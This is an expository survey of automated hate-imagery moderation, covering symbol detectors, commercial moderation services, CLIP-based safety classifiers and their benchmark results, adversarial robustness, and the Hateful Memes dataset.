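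### One wrong entry, many removals

Matching can also wrongly remove harmless posts. In September 2020, during protests in Colombia over a police killing, a Facebook user there posted a cartoon in the style of the national police crest. It showed three officers beating a person on the ground, with a caption that Meta translated as "Baton and Kick". Meta removed the post in January 2022 because a reviewer had mistakenly put the cartoon in an image bank for criminal organizations. The cartoon was political criticism and broke none of Meta's rules.

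As a safeguard, Meta required two reviewers to agree before adding an image to this bank. It then removed every identical post it found. Of the 215 people who appealed, 210 won, but each successful appeal restored only that person's post and left the cartoon in the bank. The user whose case reached the Oversight Board lost the appeal because a reviewer decided that the cartoon broke a different rule, against incitement to violence.

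The run of successful appeals set off an automatic alert to Meta's engineers, but the cartoon was still in the bank a month later, when the Board took up the case. Meta restored the remaining posts and canceled the penalties on users' accounts only after that. The Board learned how many posts Meta had removed using the bank, but Meta didn't allow it to publish the number.

The Board asked Meta to recheck stored images whose removals users often overturn on appeal, to set a time limit for removing wrong entries, and to publish error rates for each policy. At the time, Meta had no accuracy figures for its banks broken down by policy, so it couldn't say whether such mistakes were more or less common with its hate speech bank than with the one that held the cartoon.

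## Detectors and commercial services for hate symbols

A new photograph of a marcher with a swastika flag won't match anything in a database of known images, so a service needs a model that can recognize the flag itself. Logos are a useful target because organized groups choose to display them. *How did we get to a deep learning model for symbol recognition* (Zaks, 2022), which describes work at the moderation company ActiveFence, explains that these groups often leave their names out of posts to avoid moderation but still add an identifying mark, because they want credit for the material and want followers to feel that they belong.

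### How a detector finds a symbol

An object detector takes an image and returns a list of boxes, each with a class, such as "swastika", and a confidence score between 0 and 1. It works in roughly four steps:

1. Resize the image to a fixed size and compute a grid of numbers that describes the edges, colors and shapes in each part of it.
2. Propose candidate regions that might contain an object.
3. Compute a score for every class in each region, and adjust the edges of the box.
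4. Discard boxes with low scores. Where several boxes cover the same object, keep the one with the highest score.

*More is More* (Baele, Brace and Naserian, 2025), a guide to image analysis for researchers of extremism, distinguishes two types of detector. Two-shot detectors propose regions and then classify them, which favors accuracy, while one-shot detectors do both in a single step, which favors speed. The best-known one-shot family is YOLO ("You Only Look Once").

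Ready-made versions of YOLO recognize common objects such as people, vehicles and animals. To add hate symbols, developers need training images in which someone has drawn a box around each symbol and labeled it. Training then reduces errors in classifying the symbols and in placing the boxes at the same time.

Testers measure the second error by how far the predicted box overlaps the true one:

overlap = area inside both boxes / area inside at least one box

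This measure, also called intersection over union, runs from 0 for separate boxes to 1 for identical ones. Suppose the true box around a flag is 100 pixels wide and 100 high, and the detector returns a box of the same size 25 pixels to the right. The boxes share 7,500 pixels and together cover 12,500, so the overlap is 0.60. Many tests count a detection as correct if the class is right and the overlap is at least 0.5. If the shift were 40 pixels, the overlap would be 0.43, and these tests would count both a false detection and a missed flag.

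The usual summary score for a detector is average precision, the area under the curve that shows precision at each level of recall. It is close to 1 if the detector finds nearly every symbol before it starts to produce false alarms. Mean average precision averages this score over all classes.

A whole-image classifier returns one score per class for the whole picture. It takes less work to label training data for, because annotators label each image once instead of drawing boxes. But the label doesn't show where the symbol is, so if most of the training pictures of swastikas also show crowds and red banners, the classifier may rely on the crowds and banners. A detector can make this mistake too, but its box shows a reviewer which part of the picture produced the score. That helps when the symbol is small, such as a lapel pin in a group photograph.

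### Published detectors and their results

Baele and colleagues trained a YOLO detector on images from incel communities, online groups of men who blame women for their lack of sexual relationships. The researchers sampled 11,700 images at random, searched 4,000 of them for recurring subjects and dropped any subject that appeared fewer than ten times. This left twelve classes, mostly meme characters and types of people. They drew 3,620 boxes around examples of these classes, including 13 around swastikas.

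In a test on 501 images, Baele and colleagues' detector scored 0.976 for Pepe the Frog, a cartoon character that people redraw in many forms, and below 0.5 for swastikas. They call these numbers confidence scores, but the numbers appear to be average precision. A shortage of examples alone doesn't explain the low swastika score, since a meme character called Trad Girl scored 0.995 with only 15 labeled boxes. The Trad Girl drawing hardly changes between memes, while swastikas appear on flags, skin and walls. However, the test set probably held only two or three examples each of Trad Girl and the swastika, so neither of those scores is reliable.

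A dataset built for specific gestures gave better results. In an Austrian master's thesis, *Echtzeit-Erkennung illegaler Handgesten unter Verwendung von Convolutional Neural Networks*, Kirschner (2025) trained YOLO to detect two hand gestures banned in Austria, the Nazi salute and the wolf salute of Turkish ultranationalists. With 800 training images, the detector reached a mean average precision of 90% at an overlap threshold of 0.5. This score doesn't show how often the detector would flag pictures of people waving or pointing, which a social network would have to process in large numbers.

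A tool for reporters covers the widest range of symbols. *The Political Visual Literacy App* (Jhaveri, Karaman and colleagues, 2020) describes two systems built at Columbia University. One looks for flags in a photograph and then assigns each to one of 15 political flags. It correctly named 81% of 186 flags in real news photographs. The researchers collected those 186 by running their flag detector over the photographs, so the test leaves out any flags the detector missed. Unless it missed none, the full system finds and correctly names less than 81% of all flags.

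In the second system, a reporter finds a symbol on a hat, a T-shirt or an area of skin and zooms in on it, and a classifier compares the crop with 52 known symbols. The classifier's accuracy was 83%, averaged so that each symbol counted equally. This figure measures only recognition. A platform would also have to detect the symbols, because it has no reporter to zoom in on them.

Other researchers have trained whole-image classifiers. *Identifying illicit graphic in the online community using the neural network framework* (Vega Ezpeleta, 2017), a Swedish bachelor's thesis, describes an early one that separated pictures with and without swastikas from the gaming platform Steam and the web, with an error rate of 6–9%.

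For *Detecting and classifying online dark visual propaganda*, Hashemi and Hall (2019) collected 1.2 million images from suspicious accounts and web pages over four years and labeled 120,000 by hand. Their classifier separated violent extremist propaganda from other images with 97.0% accuracy and an F1 of 97.9%, and sorted images into eight categories with 86.1% accuracy. If the F1 refers to the propaganda class, the first two figures imply that about 70% of the test images were propaganda. Propaganda makes up a far smaller share of ordinary uploads, so precision on a social network would be much lower at the same false positive rate.

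High accuracy can also come from a test that is too easy. Mussiraliyeva, Bolatbek and Temirgaziyeva (2025), in *Development of a Method for Graphical Destructive Content Analysis*, reported 95% accuracy for a classifier of Islamic State and al-Qaeda flags, but this doesn't show how well it would work on real posts. They made all 1,400 of their images by rotating, shifting, cropping or recoloring one picture of each flag, so the test images were variants of the two training pictures. The classifier also had only two possible answers, so it would label an unrelated photograph as one flag or the other.

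### Scarce training images and synthetic substitutes

Swastikas are easy to find in large numbers, but Zaks notes that the logos of obscure organizations rarely appear on the open web. Baele and colleagues note that most countries with large research sectors prohibit or tightly restrict storing images from terrorist organizations. The images are also often shocking, which makes labeling them hard on the people who do it.

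Jhaveri and colleagues first looked for ordinary news photographs on Google Images, but many results were too small or too heavily edited, and the team couldn't rule out copyright and privacy problems. Licensing terms also kept them from using commercial photo archives, so they paid individual photographers for their pictures.

Many developers make synthetic images by using a computer to combine a symbol with a background. The developer chooses the symbol and where it goes, so the class and bounding box are already known. According to Zaks, a logo that lies flat on top of a picture, like a television channel's mark in the corner of the screen, is fairly easy to imitate, but a logo within the scene, such as an emblem on a waving flag or a uniform, has to follow the folds, lighting and perspective. For these images, ActiveFence used diffusion models, the kind of model behind many AI image generators.

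Jhaveri and colleagues tested whether this works. They started with one clean graphic of each of the 15 flags, simulated it fluttering and placed the simulated flags in 15,000 protest photographs. They ran their flag detector over the photographs and kept every flag it found with an overlap above 0.5, which gave 6,543 training examples. A classifier trained on these examples reached the 81% described above. The same design trained on 425 flags from web searches reached only 64%.

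The comparison shows that many synthetic images were better than a few poor real ones, which is the choice most developers face with a rare symbol. It doesn't show that a synthetic image is as useful as a real one, because the synthetic set was about 15 times as large. The first stage did less well. The team had placed at least one flag in each of the 15,000 photographs, so the detector found fewer than half of the flags. Some were probably very small or dark, because the researchers chose size and brightness at random.

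Synthetic images help only as far as they resemble the pictures people post. Jhaveri and colleagues checked this by testing on real photographs. Zaks reports a "high level of accuracy" for ActiveFence's detector but gives no figure and describes no test.

### Why detectors miss symbols

Models miss many symbols because the symbols are small. The classifier by Mussiraliyeva and colleagues shrinks every image to 224 pixels across, which reduces a badge that takes up 2% of the picture's width to four or five pixels, too few to tell one emblem from another. Detectors usually work at higher resolution but have the same problem with smaller symbols. The scoring also penalizes the same position error more on a small box. An error of 8 pixels sideways leaves an overlap of 0.85 on a box 100 pixels wide, but only 0.43 on a box 20 pixels wide.

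Folds, sleeves and other people can hide part of a symbol. Jhaveri and colleagues note that a flag can fold in so many ways that a detector needs many examples to cover them. Zaks names poor image quality and partly hidden symbols as the main difficulties in real scenes. A faded patch or a blurred video frame has weaker edges, which lowers the detector's confidence score. If the score falls below the threshold, the detector discards the region, even if it located the symbol correctly.

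Hand-drawn and stylized versions of a symbol differ from the clean graphics a model is often trained on, a problem called distribution shift. The model has learned straight lines, even proportions and standard colors, and a version scratched into a desk may have none of these. To handle this variation, Jhaveri and colleagues collected several variants of each of their 52 symbols and randomly changed their brightness, contrast and shape during training. For Pepe the Frog, Baele and colleagues drew bounding boxes around the eyes, which nearly all versions share, instead of the whole figure, and 270 examples were enough for a high score. This method works only if the variants have some part in common.

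A detector can't recognize a symbol outside its training classes, and better images of the known symbols don't fix this. Symbols can be excluded before training begins. Baele and colleagues required a symbol to appear at least ten times, which made sense statistically but left rare symbols without a class. Apolitical's *Symbol Smart* describes a tool launched in 2019 to help municipal enforcement staff identify symbols of politically motivated hate. Developers trained the tool on about 97 symbols, but the staff faced more than 300.

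Worse, a classifier can give an unknown symbol the name of a known one. To keep out poor matches, the reporters' app returns a match only if its score is at least 1/52. But if the scores for the 52 symbols add up to 1, as they do in most classifiers of this type, the highest is always at least 1/52. The app would then offer a name for any image, including one of a symbol it was not trained on, and the reporter would have to reject the wrong names.

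To add a new symbol to a detector, someone has to notice it, confirm what it means, gather or make images of it and retrain the model. Jhaveri and colleagues planned to collect new symbols from users but accepted pictures only from trusted ones, because others might try to corrupt the training data. They left symbols used outside the United States to later work, since the same sign can mean different things in different regions. Directories can help developers find symbols and confirm their meanings. The Global Project Against Hate and Extremism's *Global Extremist Symbols Database* covers far-right groups in many countries and counts technology companies among its intended users, but developers still have to train a detector to recognize each symbol it lists.

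In 2023, years after companies had begun selling swastika detectors, Díaz and colleagues listed the detection of hateful symbols among tasks that were "not yet technically feasible". This may be because they were concerned with auditing huge image collections for any hateful symbol, while the commercial products recognized a few named ones.

### What the commercial services cover

Many websites buy image moderation from an outside company instead of training their own models, so the provider's list of categories determines which symbols they can detect. Amazon added a "Hate Symbols" category to Rekognition in October 2020, according to AWS's *Amazon Rekognition adds support for six new content moderation categories* (2020). AWS's label list (2023) divides the category into three labels.

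The documentation for Hive and for Sightengine's *Hate & Offensive Content Detection* is more specific and describes individual symbols. Clarifai's *hate-symbol-detection*, last updated in March 2022, is an object detector with only two classes, which the company chose "based on the availability of training data". The table's entries for Google's SafeSearch and OpenAI's omni-moderation are based on *Old Tricks, New Models*, a July 2026 study of commercial services by Alecci, Marchiori and colleagues. OpenAI's developer page, described earlier, is consistent with the study. The entry for Microsoft's Azure is based on Xu and colleagues' paper on SafeVision.

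| Service | Hate category for images? | What it covers | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon Rekognition | Symbols only | Nazi Party, White Supremacy, Extremist | Label and confidence |
| Azure AI Content Safety | Yes | Hate as a general category | Severity score |
| Google SafeSearch | No | Adult, spoof, medical, violence, racy | Likelihood, from very unlikely to very likely |
| OpenAI omni-moderation | No, hate is text only | Sexual content, violence, self-harm | Yes or no, and a score for each category |
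| Hive | Symbols and related imagery | Nazi, Ku Klux Klan (KKK), Confederate, Islamic State and al-Qaeda | Score for each class |
| Sightengine | Symbols and related imagery | Nazi, white supremacist, Confederate, Islamic State; a separate class for religious swastikas | Score for each class |
| Clarifai | Symbols only | Swastika, Confederate battle flag | Box, class and confidence |

An image can pass SafeSearch or OpenAI's service without being checked for hate. When Alecci and colleagues tested OpenAI's service on UnsafeBench, they kept only the sexual, violent and self-harm images, so that they would not count images from categories it doesn't cover as failures of the model.

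Services with similar category names can cover different symbols. Hive's terrorism class includes al-Qaeda's flags, while Sightengine's lists only the Islamic State flag. Sightengine also lists the Odal rune, the Celtic cross and other signs that white supremacists have adopted, none of which appear in Hive's documentation. Neither company mentions the Kolovrat, the Slavic symbol from the Oversight Board's third case. A website that serves Eastern Europe would need to ask whether either service detects it before relying on one.

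Hive's documentation also shows how much detail a usable definition requires. Its KKK class includes robes, pointed hoods and burning crosses but not photographs of the group's leaders in ordinary clothes. Its Confederate class includes half-hidden flags and the old state flag of Mississippi but not the flag of Norway, which looks similar. Drawings count the same as photographs. The word "Nazi" on a plain background doesn't count, so a service needs a text model to detect it.

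Hive and Sightengine distinguish religious swastikas from Nazi ones in different ways. Hive counts the clockwise form as Nazi and excludes the counterclockwise one, but many Hindu swastikas are also clockwise. Sightengine gives religious swastikas their own score, so a customer can allow them or send doubtful cases to a reviewer.

Customers can fill some gaps themselves. AWS's *Content Moderation* describes a tool that lets customers train Rekognition on their own labels. They need training images to do this, so they face the scarcity described above.

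### Vendors' accuracy figures

Published accuracy figures for these products are rare. Hive reports in an undated announcement that its visual hate models typically reach more than 98% recall with a false positive rate below 0.1%. These are the company's own figures, and the announcement doesn't describe the test images or give the threshold or the results for each class. The models classify whole images, and Hive trained its hate model, which also covers text, on more than 25 million human judgments.

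Even if both figures are correct, most flagged images may not be hateful. Suppose one image in 10,000 shows a symbol the models cover. Of 10 million uploads, 1,000 would show one, and a system with 98% recall would flag 980 of them. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, it would also flag about 10,000 images without one, so only about 9% of the flagged images would contain a symbol. A false positive rate well below 0.1% would raise this share considerably, so "below 0.1%" is too vague for a customer who wants to remove posts automatically.

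An outside test would need images that Hive hadn't used for training, labeled by independent annotators who followed Hive's published definitions. If the test included symbols outside those definitions, such as Celtic crosses, it would measure coverage and recall together. The tester would have to fix the thresholds in advance and report each class separately, since good results on thousands of easily recognized swastikas could hide poor results on KKK insignia in a combined score.

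The necessary size of the test set depends on the claim. If a detector misses none of 150 symbols in a class, the tester can claim recall above 98% for that class with 95% confidence, but a single miss would mean testing more. Supporting a false positive rate below 0.1% would take about 3,000 harmless images with no false alarms, and those images should be a random sample of real uploads. A second set of look-alikes, such as temple decorations and Norwegian flags, would show which harmless images the system confuses with hate symbols, but its error rate would be a poor estimate of the rate on ordinary uploads. The test symbols should include small, worn, partly hidden and hand-drawn examples in roughly the proportions in which people post them, which the tester could estimate from a large random sample of posts.

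## General image-safety classifiers

General image-safety classifiers score the whole picture, usually for several kinds of harm at once. A symbol detector flags only images that contain a symbol on its list, so it misses most racist caricatures. AI developers use general classifiers to screen training data and to check the output of image generators. Most of the freely available ones are CLIP with a small trained part on top.

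### Linear probes and Q16

CLIP turns an image into an embedding v, which has 768 numbers in one widely used version. The simplest part to add is a linear probe:

p = σ(w · v + b), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The probe multiplies each number in v by the matching weight in w, adds up the products and adds a constant b. The sigmoid function σ then turns the total into a score p between 0 and 1. For example, if a toy embedding is (0.9, 0.2, 0.4), the weights are (2, −1, 0.5) and b = −1, the products add up to 1.8, the total is 0.8 and the score is 0.69.

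To train a probe, a developer collects labeled images and adjusts w and b until the scores match the labels as closely as possible, leaving CLIP unchanged. Training sets only 769 numbers, so a few hundred images can be enough. But a probe can use only the information in the embedding. If CLIP gave a tattooed swastika and a tattooed rose almost the same embedding, no choice of weights would separate them.

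Q16, the widely used classifier that compares an image with two learned text embeddings, comes from Schramowski, Tauchmann and Kersting (2022), in *Can Machines Help Us Answering Question 16 in Datasheets*. Question 16 belongs to a standard questionnaire for documenting datasets, and asks whether the data might offend, insult or threaten people who view it. Q16 computes

p(negative) = e^(s₋) / (e^(s₋) + e^(s₊))

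where s₋ is the cosine similarity between v and a learned list of numbers z₋, which represents morally negative images, and s₊ is the similarity between v and z₊, which represents positive ones. Both lists start as CLIP's embeddings of short sentences that describe an image as being about something negative or something positive. Training then adjusts the two lists and leaves CLIP alone.

Q16 is a kind of linear probe. Dividing the top and bottom of the fraction by e^(s₋) gives p = σ(s₋ − s₊). If every list is scaled to length 1, s₋ − s₊ equals (z₋ − z₊) · v, a probe with weights z₋ − z₊ and no constant. The sentences mainly provide a good starting point for the weights. Before any training, they did about as well as probes that used all the training images on older image-recognition networks. With only 60 training images, the larger CLIP models passed 90% accuracy.

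Q16's training images came from the Socio-Moral Image Database, 2,941 pictures that 2,716 people had rated from morally bad to morally good. The pictures cover themes such as harm, inequality, degradation and discrimination, so Q16 learned a broad idea of what is morally bad rather than any platform's definition of hate. It reached 96.3% accuracy on held-out images from the same database, but this test was easier than real moderation because it left out the 43% of pictures with middling ratings. Schramowski and colleagues built Q16 to help people document datasets and advised against using it to remove images, but others have since used it as a safety filter.

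### What UnsafeBench tested

Qu and colleagues built UnsafeBench partly because nobody had thoroughly tested these classifiers on images outside their training data. The dataset contains 10,146 images, 4,048 of them unsafe, in 11 categories that range from hate and harassment to spam. About half the images come from LAION-5B, a public collection of 5.85 billion captioned web images. The rest come from Lexica, a gallery of AI-generated images made mostly with Stable Diffusion.

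Five of the eight classifiers they tested were conventional. Besides Q16, these were:

- MultiHeaded, which has five linear probes on top of CLIP, one each for sexual, violent, shocking, hateful and political images, and learned from 800 AI-generated images
- Stable Diffusion's built-in filter, which blocks an image if its CLIP embedding is too close to any of 20 sensitive concepts, such as nudity
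- NSFW_Detector, a small neural network on top of CLIP that looks for sexual images
- NudeNet, which also looks for sexual images but doesn't use CLIP, and learned from about 160,000 images that software had labeled

The other three were vision-language models from 2023, GPT-4V and the smaller open models LLaVA and InstructBLIP. Each model's answer for an image was the majority across the three versions of the instruction. GPT-4V had the highest overall F1, 0.709, against 0.559 for InstructBLIP and 0.549 for LLaVA. But it cost about $20 and took 50 minutes per 1,000 images, which made it impractical for large collections at the time.

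### Results on hate

Only five of the eight classifiers cover hate. The hate category has 990 images, and the annotators judged 160 of them hateful. The last row of the table shows the F1 that a system would get by flagging every image, calculated from these counts.

| Classifier | F1 on all hate-category images | Real-world images | AI-generated images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q16 | 0.533 | 0.641 | 0.336 |
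| GPT-4V | 0.423 | 0.556 | 0.254 |
| MultiHeaded | 0.292 | 0.320 | 0.225 |
| InstructBLIP | 0.270 | 0.351 | 0.178 |
| LLaVA | 0.210 | 0.227 | 0.169 |
| Flagging every image | 0.278 | 0.354 | 0.178 |

LLaVA and InstructBLIP did worse overall than flagging every image would have, and MultiHeaded did barely better. Only Q16 and GPT-4V were clearly useful. Q16 missed 31% of the 160 hateful images and flagged 17% of the harmless ones, for about 138 false alarms. GPT-4V missed only 14% of the hateful images but flagged 43% of the harmless ones, for about 353 false alarms.

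Q16 has the highest F1 score, but a platform that worries most about missed images might still prefer GPT-4V. Neither false positive rate is a good guide to performance on ordinary uploads, because the harmless images came from searches for hateful ones and so probably include many look-alikes. The researchers also counted any refusal to answer as "unsafe", which may account for some of GPT-4V's false alarms.

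Both classifiers missed some tattooed swastikas and a widely shared antisemitic caricature. CLIP's embedding summarizes the whole picture, so a tattoo on an arm may hardly affect it, and Q16's training on moral ratings did little to teach it to recognize particular symbols. Q16 does better when the hateful content fills the picture. *Now You See the Hate* (2026) reproduces results from *Hate in Plain Sight* in which Q16 flagged 69.6% of plainly shown hate speech messages and 84.6% of plainly shown hate symbols. These percentages are consistent with a very small test, perhaps 23 messages and 39 symbols.

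Qu and colleagues concluded that classifiers perform much worse on hateful images than on sexual or shocking ones, for which the average F1 was close to 0.8. Part of the gap comes from the share of unsafe images in each category, which was about 65% for sexual images and 16% for hate. Flagging every image would therefore give an F1 of 0.79 on sexual images and 0.28 on hate. Measured against that baseline, Q16's F1 of 0.533 on hate is a bigger improvement than GPT-4V's 0.847 on sexual images. A fair comparison between categories would need recall and false positive rates for each.

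### Newer models and newer tests

These models are now old. *SingGuard* (2026), a paper on a newer guard model, reports overall F1 scores on UnsafeBench for several later models. OpenAI's GPT-5.1 scored 0.543 and Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 0.496, both well below the 0.709 that GPT-4V scored two years earlier. Qwen3-VL-235B, a large open model, scored 0.721, and the guard model GuardReasoner-VL scored 0.842.

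GPT-5.1 is unlikely to be worse than GPT-4V at understanding images. The two tests used different procedures, and *SingGuard* lists the benchmark at 2,040 images, which suggests it used only a part set aside for testing. UnsafeBench also defines "unsafe" unusually broadly. It follows the old DALL·E policy, which covered politicians, ballot boxes and people who are ill, and a newer model may reasonably call such pictures safe. Alecci and colleagues warn that the benchmark's labels may not match the policies of moderation systems. *SingGuard* doesn't break its UnsafeBench scores down by category, so the scores can't show whether newer models find more of the benchmark's hateful images. On the separate Hateful Memes test set, GPT-5.1 scored 0.878 and Gemini 3 Pro 0.872, but the paper lists neither Q16 nor GPT-4V there.

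*Harmful Content Generation in Text-to-Image Models* (Giakoumoglou, Schinas and Papadopoulos, October 2026) reports results for hate separately from other harms. It compares three moderation systems against human labels on 1,500 AI-generated images. ShieldGemma, a guard model from Google, flagged 56.0% of the hateful images, but only 22.4% of the images it flagged were hateful. Amazon's Rekognition flagged 6.8% of the hateful images with no false alarms, and OpenAI's moderation service flagged 4.3%.

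These figures mostly reflect which categories each system covers. ShieldGemma and OpenAI's service have no hate category for images, so the researchers used each system's highest score in any category, and Rekognition covers only symbols. All three systems did no better than chance on harmful stereotypes, with AUROCs of 0.46 to 0.49. On the same set of AI-generated images, OpenAI's service had an AUROC of 0.94 for violence, a category it does cover. The explanation Giakoumoglou and colleagues suggest, that systems trained on real photographs struggle with AI-generated pictures, therefore can't be the main reason for the low scores.

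### Real-world and AI-generated images

Qu and colleagues combined the two sources to measure distribution shift. The AI-generated images were on average noisier and more complex than the real-world ones, and CLIP's embeddings of the two kinds formed largely separate groups. In detecting hate, Q16 had an F1 score of 0.641 on real-world images and 0.336 on AI-generated ones. GPT-4V scored 0.556 and 0.254.

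Much of this drop comes from the lower share of hateful images in the AI-generated set, not from how the images look. Hateful images made up 22% of the real-world hate category (116 of 539) but only 10% of the AI-generated one (44 of 451), and F1 falls when hateful images are rarer. If each classifier had made errors at the same rates on both sets, Q16's F1 would still have fallen from about 0.60 to 0.43, more than half of its reported drop, and GPT-4V's from 0.50 to 0.30, about two thirds of its drop. MultiHeaded also scored lower on the AI-generated hate images, though it was trained only on AI-generated images. With only 44 hateful images in the AI-generated set, each one changes recall by more than two percentage points.

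The results on violence are better evidence of distribution shift. Violent pictures made up a larger share of the AI-generated set (45%) than of the real-world set (39%), which should have raised F1 on the AI-generated set. Q16's F1 still fell from 0.693 on real-world images to 0.612 on AI-generated ones, and GPT-4V's fell from 0.774 to 0.712, while MultiHeaded's rose from 0.247 to 0.533.

Qu and colleagues then examined the sexual and violent images that the classifiers got wrong. Among the AI-generated ones, artistic styles and grids of several small pictures were common. To test whether these features caused the errors, the researchers made 153 variants of 17 real unsafe photographs that the classifiers had got right. Q16, NudeNet and NSFW_Detector generally got fewer variants right as the style or grid became more pronounced. The content stayed the same, so the experiment shows that a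 change of form alone can cause errors. It included no hateful images, but a classifier that misses violence in a painting may well also miss racism in a caricature, which is usually a drawing.

### Adversarial perturbations

An adversarial perturbation is a small change to an image, computed so that a particular model gets the image wrong. Each pixel can change by at most a tiny fixed amount, so people see nearly the same picture. The computation uses the model's gradients, which measure how its output responds to each pixel, to make thousands of tiny changes all push the score in the same direction, whereas random changes of that size mostly cancel out.

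Qu and colleagues measured the robust accuracy of seven classifiers against random noise and three types of adversarial perturbation. They left out GPT-4V because their method of computing perturbations requires the model's gradients, which OpenAI doesn't provide. The images covered all the categories that each classifier handles, and the researchers don't report results for hate separately.

On real-world images, the average robust accuracy was 0.30 to 0.51 for the conventional classifiers and 0.56 to 0.73 for the vision-language models. On AI-generated images, it was 0.29 to 0.44 and 0.63 to 0.67, respectively. Including random noise inflates these averages, because it changed at most about one in a thousand of the conventional classifiers' decisions. For adversarial perturbations alone, the averages on real-world images were 0.07 to 0.34 for the conventional classifiers and 0.42 to 0.65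 for the vision-language models.

NudeNet, the only one of the seven that doesn't build on a large pretrained model, had the lowest robust accuracy. The conventional classifiers also tended to be less confident about AI-generated images. This may be why perturbations changed more decisions on those images, since a score close to the threshold needs only a small change to cross it.

LLaVA had the highest robust accuracy of the seven on both kinds of image but the lowest F1 score on hate, so its robustness is of little use to a platform looking for hateful images.

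Commercial services don't reveal their gradients, but in July 2026 Alecci and colleagues found that simple image changes still altered some decisions by three of them. The researchers' comparison across the services used only sexual images.

### Retraining on AI-generated images

PerspectiveVision, Qu and colleagues' proposed fix, is a version of LLaVA trained further on 80% of UnsafeBench, including its AI-generated images. Its prompt lists the unsafe categories, and the model labels an image as safe or identifies the category it violates. To make the model follow the list, the researchers also trained it to label each unsafe image "safe" when the list left out the category that image violated. A platform can therefore choose which categories to apply.

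On the remaining 20% of UnsafeBench, PerspectiveVision's F1 was 0.844 and GPT-4V's was 0.717. Eleven linear probes on CLIP, one per category, did slightly better than PerspectiveVision, with 0.859. But the probes did worst on five other datasets of unsafe images, where the researchers report average F1 scores of 0.836 for PerspectiveVision, 0.830 for GPT-4V and 0.752 for the probes. The plain averages of the scores they list are lower, at 0.81, 0.79 and 0.70, but the probes still come last. Both sets of averages show that the probes had learned to recognize UnsafeBench's images better than unsafe images in general.

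Training also raised LLaVA's average robust accuracy from about 0.7 to 0.952 on UnsafeBench and 0.912 on a separate set of AI-generated images. This is surprising because none of the training images were perturbed. The researchers stopped each search for a damaging change after a fixed number of steps, so a longer search might have found more.

These results don't measure how well PerspectiveVision detects hate. The researchers report no separate hate score for it, and the other datasets cover sexual images, self-harm, violence, morally negative pictures and a mixture of themes that includes hate. UnsafeBench has only 160 hateful images, so about 128 would have been available for training and 32 for testing.

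### Adversarial training and robust CLIP encoders

Adversarial training targets perturbations directly, by teaching the model on the most damaging versions of its training images. Its objective has a maximum inside a minimum:

min over θ of the average over (x, y) of [ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(f_θ(x + δ), y) ]

Here x is a training image with label y, f_θ is the model with weights θ, and L is the loss, a number that grows as the model's answer gets further from the label. The inner step looks for the change δ, no larger than the limit ε, that raises the loss the most. The outer step adjusts the weights to lower the loss on the altered image. Training repeats both steps for every batch of images, which makes it much slower than ordinary training, and the resulting model often makes more errors on unaltered images.

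Because so many classifiers share CLIP, a more robust CLIP could improve all of them at once. In *Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics*, Croce, Schlarmann and colleagues (2025) trained CLIP's image encoder with a variant of adversarial training that needs no labels. The inner step finds the change to an image that moves its embedding furthest from the original CLIP's embedding of the unaltered image, and the outer step adjusts the encoder to reduce that distance. The new encoder's embeddings stay close to the old ones, so it can replace the original in an existing system.

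The researchers tested the robust encoder on sexual images, giving each image the class of the most similar picture in a labeled set of 1,500. Without perturbations, the robust encoder recognized 92.2% of the unsafe images and ordinary CLIP recognized 91.6%. With perturbations, the robust encoder recognized 75.0% and ordinary CLIP only 4.2%. The researchers assumed that whoever altered the images had a copy of the encoder but didn't know which labeled pictures the system stored.

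The robust encoder also wrongly flagged more harmless images. In a simpler test with only two classes, safe and unsafe, it flagged 7.8% of unaltered safe images, compared with 4.6% for ordinary CLIP. Croce and colleagues also combined it with the detector that LAION, the group behind LAION-5B, uses to filter sexual images. The system then caught 91.0% of perturbed unsafe images, up from 28.2%, but it also flagged 10.4% of unaltered safe images, up from 1.8%. At those rates, it would raise about 86,000 more false alarms for every million harmless uploads.

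The robust encoder hasn't been tested on hateful images, and its results may not hold for them. Sexual images tend to resemble each other, so the nearest labeled image is a good predictor of an image's class. But a photograph of a neo-Nazi march can look much like one of a museum exhibit about it, and a stable embedding doesn't help if it doesn't separate the two.

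## Classifying memes by their picture and words together

"Love the way you smell today" is a compliment on its own but an insult when written over a photograph of a skunk. *The Hateful Memes Challenge* (Kiela, Firooz and colleagues, 2020) uses this example to show why software has to process a meme's picture and words together. The example is rude rather than hateful because the researchers didn't want to print real hateful memes, but many of those work the same way.

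### The Hateful Memes dataset

Kiela and colleagues at Facebook made a dataset of 10,000 memes to test whether models can combine a meme's picture and words. They began with more than a million images from public social media groups in the United States. Removing duplicates and images that weren't memes left 162,000. Annotators then discarded memes that weren't in English, that showed nudity or similar material, or that contained slurs, which a text classifier can detect without the picture. This left about 46,000.

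The researchers didn't have clear rights to the original pictures, so the annotators rebuilt the memes. They put each meme's original words over a licensed stock photograph that preserved the meaning, and dropped the meme if they couldn't find one. Other annotators rated the rebuilt memes as hateful, not hateful or unsure. Their agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.68, and experts settled the serious disagreements.

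For each hateful meme, the annotators then tried to make benign confounders, which are harmless memes that differ from the hateful one only in the picture or only in the words. For the skunk meme, they could replace the skunk with roses, or keep the skunk and change the words to "skunks have a very particular smell". The test set of 1,000 memes contains five types in fixed proportions:

- hateful memes that need both the picture and the words (40%)
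- memes whose picture or words are hateful alone, nearly always the words (10%)
- confounders with a new picture (20%)
- confounders with new words (20%)
- other harmless memes (10%)

A text-only model gives a hateful meme and its picture-swapped confounder, a harmless version with the same words and a different picture, the same score, so it gets one of them wrong. If the test set includes a separate hateful original for each of these confounders, a text-only model can classify at most 80% of the memes correctly. The same limit applies to a picture-only model.

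The design makes the test demanding but also artificial. The photographs are clean stock images, the dataset supplies the words as typed text, and half of the test memes are hateful. A score on it measures how well a model combines a picture with words, not what share of the hateful memes on a social network the model would catch.

### First results and the 2020 competition

*Detecting Hate Speech in Memes Using Multimodal Deep Learning Approaches* (Velioglu and Rose, 2020) reports that in the first published results, the best model classified 64.7% of the test memes correctly, compared with 84.7% for trained annotators. A system that flagged nothing would have scored 50%. An updated version of Kiela and colleagues' paper revises the best model's score to 69.5%. Picture-only models had AUROCs of 0.54 to 0.58, barely better than guessing, and a text-only model had 0.69.

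Facebook also ran a competition with 3,173 participants, ranked by AUROC on 2,000 new memes. The winner, Ron Zhu, reached 0.845 by combining several kinds of large pretrained model. Zhu also gave these models information about the pictures, including people's race and gender, which came from cloud services and other models.

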